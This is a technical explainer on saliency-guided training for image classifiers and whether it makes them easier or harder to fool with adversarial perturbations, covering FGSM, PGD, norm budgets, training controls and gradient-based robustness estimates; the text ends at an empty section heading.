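# Saliency-guided training and adversarial robustness: does relying on high-gradient pixels make an image classifier easier to fool?

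## The question and the concepts it needs

Saliency-guided training aims to make it clearer which pixels an image classifier's prediction depends on. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) introduced it in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. The procedure replaces the pixels that matter least to the current model with random values and penalises the model if its output changes. Two small studies then measured how this affects a classifier's resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to make the classifier err. In *Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?*, Karkehabadi (2023) found the resulting classifiers easier to fool than ordinary ones, but in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique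 (2024) found them harder to fool.

Both studies used the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and they had two attacks in common. So their answers can't both hold for the method in general, and possibly neither does.

A better-known result concerns the reverse effect: adversarial training, which trains a model on images perturbed to fool it, also tends to make the model's explanations cleaner. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why this happens in two-layer networks. The result does not imply that training for clean explanations makes a model robust.

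### One gradient, two uses

Suppose a classifier must assign a greyscale image of four pixels, each with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), to class A or class B. It computes a score $z = w^\top x + b$ from the pixels $x$ and answers A if the score is positive. If the weights are $w = (3, -2, 0.5, -0.5)$, the constant is $b = -0.5$ and the image is $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5)$, the score is 0.5 and the classifier answers A, which is correct.

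The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output, or of its loss, with respect to each input pixel. It measures how fast the output or loss changes as one pixel brightens and the others stay fixed. For this classifier, the gradient of the output is $w$. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, but a single backward pass through the network, the procedure also used in training, computes it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turns this gradient into a saliency map by taking its absolute value at each pixel and, for colour images, keeping the largest value among the colour channels. For the four-pixel image, the map is (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5), so the first two pixels are the high-gradient pixels.

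Simonyan and colleagues also explained that pixels with large gradients "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". These are roughly the pixels an attacker looks for.

An attacker works with the loss, which training tries to minimize and which grows as the model gives the true class less probability. For an image of class A, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ and its gradient is about $-0.38\,w$. The attacker can raise the loss by brightening pixels where the gradient is positive and darkening pixels where it is negative. Suppose the attacker may shift each pixel by 0.1.

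| Pixel | Brightness | Output gradient | Saliency | Loss gradient | Attacker's change | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | −1.13 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | 2 | 0.76 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | +0.1 | 0.6 |

The score drops from 0.5 to −0.1, so the classifier now predicts B. The two high-gradient pixels account for 0.5 of that 0.6 drop. The attacker moved all four pixels by the same amount because this attack uses only the sign of the gradient. The saliency map discards the sign and shows only the gradient's size.

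Faint pixels matter more in a real image than this example suggests, because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this with a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the average weight has size $m$ and the image has $n$ pixels, shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can change the score by as much as $\varepsilon m n$. Even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, this total grows with the number of pixels, and an MNIST digit has 784.

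The two gradients also differ when there are more than two classes. The gradient of the loss combines the gradients of all the class scores, and a pixel with no influence on the winning class's score may still raise the score of another class. That pixel would look blank on the saliency map for the winning class but still be useful to an attacker.

### What the attacker may change

Without a limit, an attacker could simply swap the picture for another one. The limit is the budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation $\delta$ allowed, and it means nothing until someone says how to measure $\delta$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three measures in common use:

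- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The attacker may spread the change thinly over the image or concentrate it.
- The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels. The attacker may change only a few, but each by as much as the brightness range permits. This is the setting of few-pixel attacks.

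The attack in the table has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 and an ℓ0 norm of 4. Now suppose the attacker instead darkens the first pixel alone, from 0.6 to 0.4. The score again falls by 0.6 and the answer again flips. The ℓ2 norm is still 0.2, but the ℓ∞ norm has doubled and the ℓ0 norm has dropped to 1. A budget of 0.1 in ℓ∞ forbids the second attack, and a budget of one pixel forbids the first. An ℓ2 budget of 0.2 allows both, along with a better one that changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient and lowers the score by about 0.73. (*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this proportional version, which divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm.)

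So a training method that moves gradient from many pixels to a few could plausibly help against one kind of attacker and hurt against another. Both Karkehabadi and Guesmi and colleagues use formulas for ℓ∞ attacks, and they disagree about the effect on those attacks.

A sensible budget depends on the images. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a shift of 0.25 leaves the digits easy to read. Guesmi and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10 at 0.025. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the norms matches human perception exactly.

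### Two attacks and what they measure

The attack on the four-pixel image was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. With $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $y$ for the true label, it is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Some papers print a minus sign instead, which is correct when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and so changes the image to lower the loss for that answer.

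For a linear classifier this single step is the worst an ℓ∞ attacker can do. For a deep network it usually isn't, since the gradient at $x$ describes the model only close to $x$ and may point elsewhere after a short move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both attack and defence:

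$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under ℓ∞, it clips any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. In the four-pixel example with $\alpha = 0.05$, two steps take the first pixel from 0.6 to 0.5. A third step would take it to 0.45, but the projection returns it to 0.5. PGD normally starts at a random point within the budget and is often repeated from several such points. Without the random start, it is the basic iterative method (BIM), which Karkehabadi also used.

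Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst case by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This evidence comes from particular networks and is not a proof, but PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

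Both formulas need the gradient of the loss, which the attacker can compute only with access to the model's architecture and all its weights. Both studies of saliency-guided training assume the attacker has this access, called white-box access. Carlini and Wagner call this assumption realistic because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and use the perturbed images against the original model.

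Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens, and its accuracy fell from 98.4% on clean images to 1% under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Because FGSM is exact for linear models, that 1% is the true worst case for the budget. For a deep network, the measured figure is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. A rise in measured robust accuracy can therefore mean that the model has become harder to fool, or only that this attack has become less effective against it.

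### Three meanings of "relying on" a pixel

The claim that a classifier relies on its high-gradient pixels can mean at least three things, and someone arguing about robustness can switch between them without anyone noticing.

Relying on high-gradient pixels can mean that the classifier is sensitive to them. Every classifier has some pixels with larger gradients than the rest, so this meaning is almost uninformative unless we also state how large the gradients are. To explain his result, Karkehabadi conjectures that training which highlights the main object's pixels also makes that object the natural target for attacks that follow the gradient. But those pixels can stand out more in the saliency map because the faint pixels got fainter, even if the strong ones did not change.

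Even the size of a gradient needs careful interpretation. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts that Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. This is possible because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. Adding the same function of the image to every score changes each score's gradient, and so the saliency map computed from the scores, but leaves the loss gradient and the attack unchanged.

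A second meaning is that the classifier is insensitive to all the other pixels. Saliency-guided training enforces this property. Ismail and colleagues replace the low-gradient pixels and penalise any difference between the outputs for the original and the altered image. This penalty does not limit the size of the high gradients. For example, four-pixel classifiers with weights $(3, -2, 0, 0)$ and $(30, -20, 0, 0)$ would both incur no penalty, but the same change to the first two pixels would shift the second classifier's output far more.

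A network that learns to ignore random changes may also still be fooled by changes an attacker chooses. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random noise of the same size as the attack. FGSM still fooled it on 86% to 90% of the perturbed images, depending on the noise, compared with 89% for a network without such training and 18% for one with adversarial training. The noise helped so little because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. The comparison with saliency-guided training is loose, because its random values are much larger and fall only on selected pixels, but the result should lower confidence that masking protects even the masked pixels against a deliberate attack.

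The third meaning is that the classifier uses the pixels people consider relevant, which requires a judgement from outside the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, describe methods that penalise the distance between a model's saliency map and a reference mask, typically one drawn by human annotators. Saliency-guided training uses no such mask. Ismail and colleagues did observe that most of their maps highlighted the object and not the background, but nothing in the procedure requires this. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives the example of a hummingbird feeder, which helps to predict the label "hummingbird" without being part of the bird. A classifier that relied only on the feeder would satisfy saliency-guided training, even though people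 would not consider those pixels part of the bird.

### A robust prediction and a stable explanation

"Robustness" has a second use in this literature, for the saliency map itself. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) defines it as the requirement that similar inputs give rise to similar explanations. An attacker can go after this property separately. With $M(x)$ for the saliency map of image $x$, the problem in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) is

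$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\left(M(x), M(x+\delta)\right) \quad \text{with the predicted class unchanged and } \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

This attacker tries to make the explanation wrong while keeping the prediction correct. Such attacks work on ordinary networks, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the geometric reason. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of input space. Its output is continuous across the border between two regions, but its gradient jumps, so a tiny change to the input can substantially change the saliency map while barely affecting the prediction.

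The four-pixel classifier shows the reverse, a stable explanation with a fragile prediction. Its output gradient is $w$ for every image, so no perturbation can alter its saliency map, but a shift of 0.1 per pixel changes its prediction.

In trained networks the two properties can even move in opposite directions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained models on three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small clothing pictures, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 9.5% to 67.7%. The saliency maps became steadier under random noise, but a measure of how much they change relative to the model's outputs worsened from 11.03 to 13.12 (lower is better). On CIFAR-10 the same measure worsened less, from 2.33 to 2.55, while robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 54.3%.

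Karkehabadi and Guesmi and colleagues disagree about how robust the classifier's predictions are. Both measured how often the classifier still labeled a perturbed image correctly, so a saliency map that stays stable under attack would not, by itself, support either side.

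## Training the saliency-guided classifier and its controls

Testing whether saliency-guided training makes a classifier easier to fool requires training that classifier at least three times: with the method, without it, and with a version that masks randomly chosen pixels. Without the third model, a difference in robustness between the first two could come from the noise that masking adds to the training images rather than from the use of gradients.

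### The algorithm

For each small batch of training images, Ismail and colleagues go through five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to each input pixel.
2. Sort the pixels by that gradient, lowest first.
3. Copy the image and replace the lowest $k$ pixels in the copy with random values from the range of each colour channel.
4. Run the original and the masked copy through the model and compute the loss.
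5. Update the model's weights to reduce the loss.

If $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and $\tilde{x}$ for the masked copy, the loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\right).$$

The first term is the classification loss of standard training. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another: $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$, summed over the classes. It is zero when the two outputs are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

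Only the original image enters the classification loss. The penalty compares the model's output on the masked copy with its output on the original, not with the true label, so if the model misclassifies the original, the penalty pushes the model towards the same mistake on the copy.

The ranking also depends on the current weights, which creates a feedback loop. A pixel with a low gradient gets masked, the penalty makes the model less sensitive to it, and the pixel will then probably rank low again. The weights are random at the start of training, so the first rankings carry little information about which pixels are useful. The classification loss uses the whole image, so it can raise a useful pixel's rank again, but this isn't guaranteed.

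### One step on sixteen pixels

Take a linear classifier like the one in the four-pixel example, now with a 4-by-4 image. The second column has brightness 0.9, the other twelve pixels have brightness 0.1, and the correct class is A. The gradients of the score for A are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Row 2 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −2.0 |
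| Row 3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Row 4 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Brightness in column 2 raises the score for A, brightness in column 4 lowers it, and the other two columns have little effect on it. With a constant of −3.9, the score is 1.0, so the probability of A is 0.731 and the classification loss is 0.313.

The next step masks the half of the pixels whose gradients are smallest in absolute value, which are the eight in columns 1 and 3. In this example, the random replacement values from top to bottom are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 in column 1 and 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 in column 3. The masked image looks very different, but its score is 1.19 and the probability of A is 0.767. The KL penalty is 0.003, so with $\lambda = 1$ the total loss is about 0.317.

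In this update, the classification loss alone would raise the weight of 0.3 in the bottom row of column 3, because any brightness in an image of class A counts in favour of A. The penalty cancels about two thirds of that rise. It has almost no effect on the weights of column 2.

A single draw does not shrink every low weight, though. This draw happened to raise the score, so the penalty pushes all eight masked weights down, including those already negative. A draw that lowered the score would push them up, so the penalty pulls them towards zero only over many draws.

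### Signed or absolute gradients

The example sorted the pixels by absolute gradient, but the published notation sorts them by signed gradient. Taken literally, the notation puts the most negative gradients at the bottom of the list, so training would mask column 4 first, along with the four slightly negative pixels in columns 1 and 3.

Replacing only column 4 with the values 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 lowers the score from 1.0 to −1.1. The classifier switches to B, and the penalty is 0.51, about 150 times what it was before. Training would then push the model to ignore evidence against A. For an image of class B, with the gradient of B's score, the signs reverse and column 2 would be replaced instead. In both cases, the penalty would work against the classification loss on the pixels that separate the two classes.

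This is probably not what Ismail and colleagues intended. They treat strongly negative gradients as informative, and in their supplement they count it as a success that saliency-guided training moves the gradients of important features further from zero. In *SMOOT*, a later variant of the method, Karkehabadi, Homayoun and Sasan copy the signed notation but write that background gradients should ideally be close to zero, which again only makes sense for absolute values. In *SaliencyDecor*, another variant, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) put the absolute value into the formula.

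Readers can't tell from the notation what a particular implementation does. Anyone reusing the released code should check the line that sorts the gradients. Anyone publishing a robustness result should state which rule the model was trained under, because models trained under different rules don't test the same method.

### The other settings

Ismail and colleagues set the masked fraction $k$ to 50% on all three image sets they used: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and BIRD, a collection of photographs of 260 bird species. On MNIST, this masks 392 of 784 pixels. If $k$ is too low, training masks only pixels that the model already doesn't use, so the penalty has no effect. If $k$ is too high, training also masks pixels that the model needs to classify the image.

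Half is a convenient fraction for images with a lot of background, but it is not a universal value. For text, the fraction was 60% to 80% of the words, depending on the dataset. For synthetic time series, it ranged from 2% to 90% and was set separately for each combination of dataset and network type.

The right fraction may differ between images. In the SMOOT experiments, Karkehabadi and colleagues masked the pixels of CIFAR-10 test images, starting with those with the highest gradients. The result got steadily worse for most images, but for 16% of them it first got better, so some of the highest-gradient pixels had been making it worse. A fixed $k$ keeps those pixels from being masked.

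Ismail and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 throughout. This fixes the relative weight of the two terms, but their relative size still shifts during training. Once the model classifies nearly all training images correctly, the classification loss is tiny and the penalty can dominate. At least one later variant, SaliencyDecor, gives the same penalty a weight of 0.1.

The replacement value matters because replacing low-gradient pixels with black would leave most of an MNIST image unchanged. The background is already black, so the penalty would be close to zero however sensitive the model was to those pixels. Random values avoid this problem and also stop the model from learning to recognise one fixed filler colour. The drawback is that half of the masked image becomes coloured static, which does not occur in real photographs.

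Words have no brightness range, so Ismail and colleagues tried several replacements for text, including deletion, an "unknown" token and a random word. Repeating the last high-gradient word worked best on all three text datasets. They suspect that the best choice depends on the data, and there is no obvious reason why this wouldn't also be true for images.

The order of the outputs in the KL term matters, because $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ and $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ generally differ. Here $p$ is the model's output on the original image and $q$ is its output on the masked copy. With two classes, if the model gives class A a probability of 0.99 on the original and 0.5 on the masked copy, the penalty is 0.64. If those probabilities are swapped, the penalty is 1.61. This order therefore penalizes the model less when masking makes it unsure than when masking makes it confident. When the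 two outputs are close, the order hardly matters.

This line of the code is also worth checking, because the formula printed in *SMOOT* has the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, which would turn the penalty into a reward for changing the answer. This is presumably a misprint, since a model trained that way would be unlikely to have produced the reported results.

One can train with the penalty from scratch or use it to fine-tune an ordinary network. Fine-tuning starts from a pixel ranking that is already meaningful. It also makes the comparison with the ordinary network cleaner, because both models start from the same weights. But the ordinary network then needs the same number of extra epochs (passes through the training data) without the penalty, or the comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of longer training.

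### What the training buys

Ismail and colleagues measured the quality of their saliency maps mainly by removing pixels. They ranked the pixels of each test image by saliency, removed more and more of the highest-ranked ones, and plotted the model's accuracy. Accuracy should fall quickly if the ranking has found the pixels the model uses, so a smaller area under the curve is better. On MNIST, the area was 3360.4 for standard training, 1817.6 for saliency-guided training and 2258.8 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning achieved about 70% of the reduction that saliency-guided training did.

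Later experiments on MNIST found smaller gains from the same method. Saliency-guided training cut the area by 46% in the original work, but by 17% in Karkehabadi and colleagues' SaliencyDecor experiments (from 5353 to 4459) and by only 5% in the SMOOT experiments (from 36.35 to 34.67). The absolute figures are on different scales and the removal schedules may also differ, so even the percentages are only loosely comparable. Still, the largest gain is about ten times the smallest, which is a big difference for a small network on an easy dataset.

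Tests of this kind have a deeper problem, which is that an image with its most important pixels missing is unlike anything in the training set. Accuracy may fall because the model lost useful information or because the image is unfamiliar, and the curve doesn't show which. Ismail and colleagues discuss this difficulty. One known remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), trains a new model on images with those pixels missing. The altered images are then no longer unfamiliar, but the accuracy is that of a different model, which may have learned to use the remaining pixels.

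The problem is worse when the test compares two training methods than when it compares two saliency methods on one model. The saliency-guided model was trained on thousands of half-random images and the standard model on none, so the two may respond differently to any damaged image, regardless of how well their saliency maps rank the pixels. Removing the same number of pixels in random order from both models' test images gives some idea of how large this effect is.

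A steep curve is ambiguous evidence about robustness, because it can mean that the saliency map is accurate or that the model depends on so few pixels that losing them ruins its predictions. Such dependence would help an attacker who may change only a few pixels.

The text experiments used the ERASER benchmark, which scores explanations on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the words an explanation marks as important are deleted, so a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so a smaller drop is better. ERASER averages each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Ismail and colleagues report that saliency-guided training improved both scores on film reviews. On two other tasks, checking factual claims and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it improved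 comprehensiveness but did not clearly improve sufficiency.

The time-series experiments come closer to a real test because Ismail and colleagues built the data and knew which entries were informative. For ten datasets and four types of network, they measured what share of the entries the saliency map marked as important were informative (precision) and what share of the informative entries it marked (recall), each relative to a random ranking.

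For temporal convolutional networks, saliency-guided training raised the precision of plain-gradient saliency maps on eight of the ten datasets and their recall on nine. The results for transformers were weak, with precision rising on three datasets and recall on five. The supplement's summary of the transformer results, better recall without better precision, slightly overstates the plain-gradient results. For the LSTM, a standard kind of recurrent network, plain gradients had lower precision than a random ranking on every dataset, with or without saliency-guided training.

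So saliency-guided training improves interpretability in some settings, but the gain depends on the architecture. Researchers who train a transformer this way for a robustness study should first check whether its saliency maps got cleaner. If the maps are no better, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model concentrates on high-gradient pixels.

### What it costs

An epoch took about 75 seconds with saliency-guided training and about 24 without it. The algorithm should take about three times as long, because a standard step runs one forward and backward pass per image, while a saliency-guided step runs three, one for the ranking and one for each of the two images.

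On CIFAR-10, Ismail and colleagues needed an average of 118 epochs for standard training, 124 for saliency-guided training from scratch and 70 for fine-tuning. At the speeds above, these take about 47, 155 and 88 minutes. Fine-tuning therefore saves about 67 minutes over saliency-guided training from scratch if an ordinary network is already available, but only about 20 minutes if that network has to be trained first.

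The effect on clean accuracy varies more than the original results suggest:

| Source | Dataset and network | Standard | Saliency-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Ismail and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Ismail and colleagues | BIRD, VGG16 | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues, SaliencyDecor | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
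| Karkehabadi and colleagues, SMOOT | CIFAR-10, small transformer | 95.65% | 96.05% |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues, SMOOT | CIFAR-100, small transformer | 75.75% | 78.10% |

With the same ResNet-18 architecture on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by half a point in one study and 1.7 points in another. The transformers gained accuracy, by more than two points on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs, sorted into 100 classes). These results are too mixed to say whether the method lowers accuracy in general. In a robustness test, the two models will therefore often start from different clean accuracies.

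### The models to compare

Saliency-guided training teaches a network to give the same answer when large parts of an image turn into noise, and it uses the gradient to choose those parts. Either feature of the method could change the model's robustness, so a comparison with standard training measures only their combined effect.

To separate them, one trains a third model with the same loss, the same $k$ and $\lambda$, and the same kind of random values, but masks pixels chosen at random. If this model and the saliency-guided one are equally easy to fool, the gradients probably had nothing to do with the effect. If the saliency-guided model differs from both other models, the choice of pixels matters, and explanations based on high-gradient pixels become much more credible.

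The "random baseline" in the plots of Ismail and colleagues ranks pixels at random when testing a finished model. Their results do not include a model trained with random masking.

In the 4-by-4 example, a randomly masked half of the image will on average contain four of the eight pixels that matter, so the penalty will usually be far above 0.003. With identical settings, the penalty therefore affects the control's training more strongly than the saliency-guided model's, and the control may lose more clean accuracy. One could lower $\lambda$ for the control until the average penalty or the clean accuracy matches, but then the two models would differ in $\lambda$ as well as in how the masked pixels are chosen. It is probably safest to train the control both ways and check whether the conclusion holds in both cases.

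All the models should otherwise share the same architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, image preprocessing and stopping rule. Some of these interact with the saliency-guided method. For example, the MNIST network of Ismail and colleagues uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Unless the same units are switched off for the original and masked images, their outputs differ even when no pixel has changed, and part of the penalty then comes from dropout rather than masking. The random-masking control should handle dropout in the same way as the saliency-guided model.

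Each model also needs several runs from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images. A half-point difference on CIFAR-10 can easily come from the seed alone. Without the spread over seeds, we can't tell whether a difference in robustness between two networks comes from the training method.

Clean accuracy is the hardest property to match across the models. An image that a model gets wrong before any attack usually also counts as an error in robust accuracy, so a model with clean accuracy 1.7 points lower may have lower robust accuracy for that reason alone. One can compare saved versions of the models that have equal clean accuracy, but stopping one model's training earlier can also change its gradients. A simpler option is to also report the share of each model's correctly classified images that the attack caused it to misclassify. If this measure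 and robust accuracy rank the models differently, the difference in clean accuracy explains much of the difference in robust accuracy.

### Later variants

The main later variants change which pixels they mask or what the network does with its internal features, but none fills the gap in the evidence on adversarial attacks.

SMOOT replaces the fixed $k$ with a separate one for each image, which starts at 50% and can move between 20% and 80%. After each step, Karkehabadi and colleagues compare the model's highest class probability on the masked copy with the one on the original. They mask more of that image in the next epoch if masking raised the probability, and less if masking lowered it. Changes in the next few classes' probabilities also count, with a smaller weight. On MNIST, the number of masked pixels ended up between 234 and 544, with a median of 388, so a typical image still had about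 half of its pixels masked. The area under the removal curve fell from 34.67 for ordinary saliency-guided training to 33.16 on MNIST, and from 39.91 to 36.18 on Fashion-MNIST. The experiments cover accuracy, saliency maps and pixel removal, but not adversarial perturbations.

HLGM (2024), from Karkehabadi, Latibari, Homayoun and Sasan, masks pixels with high gradients as well as low ones. That could matter for robustness, because the original method leaves the high-gradient pixels alone. Its title refers to better accuracy, and the summary of it in *SaliencyDecor* lists better accuracy and better saliency maps but does not mention attacks.

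In SaliencyDecor, Karkehabadi and colleagues argue instead that redundant features inside the network blur the saliency map. If two features carry the same information, the gradient spreads over both. They therefore whiten the features during training, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They do this in groups of 64 to keep the computation manageable. They also add a third loss term that penalises any remaining correlation, and lower the masked fraction to 25%.

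On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 reached 95.1% clean accuracy, slightly more than with standard training. Masking 25%, 50% and 75% of the pixels gave accuracies of 95.12%, 94.75% and 94.96%, respectively. Karkehabadi and colleagues interpret this as support for moderate masking, but accuracy was lowest at 50%, and the differences are small enough to be noise.

*SaliencyDecor* uses the word "robustness" in the heading for its pixel-removal test, which could mislead a reader skimming for evidence on adversarial robustness. A faster loss of accuracy counts as a better result in this test, but would count as a worse one in a robustness test.

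### Training on human-drawn masks

Methods that train a model's saliency maps to match human-drawn masks are also called saliency-guided training, but their results don't carry over to the procedure of Ismail and colleagues. Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, class that procedure separately, as annotation-free. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, use the human-guided version on chest X-rays, iris scans and synthetic faces. Their maps come from features in the network's last layers, not from input gradients, and no term in the basic loss trains the model to ignore random changes to the unmarked pixels. The usual aim is better performance on unfamiliar data. Crum and Czajka (2025), in *SAGE*, warn that methods of this kind often rely on internal model mechanisms that may be unreliable, and Piland and colleagues give an example. They supplied false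 human maps that marked only the edges of the image, and most of their models learned to produce maps pointing at the edges, even though the classification didn't depend on them.

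## Predicting the effect from the gradients

The input gradients of the trained models roughly predict which one is easier to fool, and computing them takes only a few backward passes per image. The prediction also shows how saliency-guided training would have to change a network's gradients to make the network more or less robust.

### How much damage a budget allows

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $g^\top \delta$, which is each pixel's gradient times its change, summed over the pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker does best with the FGSM step, which moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, so that pixel $i$ adds $\varepsilon |g_i|$. An ℓ2 attacker does best by pointing $\delta$ along $g$. This gives

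$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} g^\top \delta = \varepsilon \|g\|_2.$$

Both are cases of the rule that the largest first-order rise in the loss is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the loss gradient $g$. The dual norm is the largest value of $g^\top \delta$ when the perturbation $\delta$ has size 1 in the attacker's norm. By the same reasoning, if an attacker may change only ten pixels, by up to 1 each, the largest first-order rise is the sum of the ten largest absolute gradients.

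In the four-pixel example, the absolute loss gradients add up to 2.27, so the rule predicts a rise of 0.227 for a shift of 0.1. The actual rise is 0.270, because the loss gets steeper as the score falls.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the rule on deep networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties and with several kinds of adversarial training, each at many strengths, and attacked them with PGD. When they plotted vulnerability against the average size of the loss gradient, the networks fell almost on a single curve, whatever the training method. But their attack budget was 0.005 of the brightness range, a fifth of the 0.025 at which Guesmi and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10, so the rule has less support at the budgets in dispute.

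They also found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, so the forecast should use gradients measured on test images. They found too that continuing to train after the training loss had bottomed out sometimes improved clean accuracy but badly damaged robustness. A saliency-guided model that trained for longer than its control could therefore look less robust just because of the extra training.

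### Distance to the boundary

The loss gradient has a weakness as a forecast, which is that it also depends on how confident the model is. For a linear classifier there is a better measure. To change the answer, the attacker must bring the score $w^\top x + b$ to zero, and a budget of $\varepsilon$ can move the score by at most $\varepsilon \|w\|_*$, where the star marks the dual norm. The smallest budget that works is therefore

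$$\text{distance to the boundary} = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

For the four-pixel classifier, this is 0.5/6 = 0.083 in ℓ∞ and 0.5/3.67 = 0.136 in ℓ2. A shift of 0.1 per pixel was enough because it exceeds the ℓ∞ value of 0.083.

Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten does not change the distance or the label the classifier gives any image. But it makes the classifier far more confident, so the loss gradient shrinks to less than a fifth of its former size. The first-order rule predicts that a shift of 0.1 will raise the loss by 0.04, but the actual rise is 1.31. Someone who compared only loss gradients would wrongly conclude that the rescaled classifier was more robust.

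Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, extend the distance to networks with several classes. They use the ℓ2 norm. With the ℓ1 norm, which suits ℓ∞ attacks, their formula becomes

$$\min_{j \neq c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_c(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|_1},$$

where $z_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $c$ is the predicted class. The formula would be exact if the network were linear all the way to the boundary. It usually isn't, but on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimate still came fairly close to the distances that actual attacks found. It also uses only differences between scores, so adding the same function to every score leaves it unchanged. The median of this distance over the test images is probably the best single number to compare before running any attack.

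### Spreading sensitivity or concentrating it

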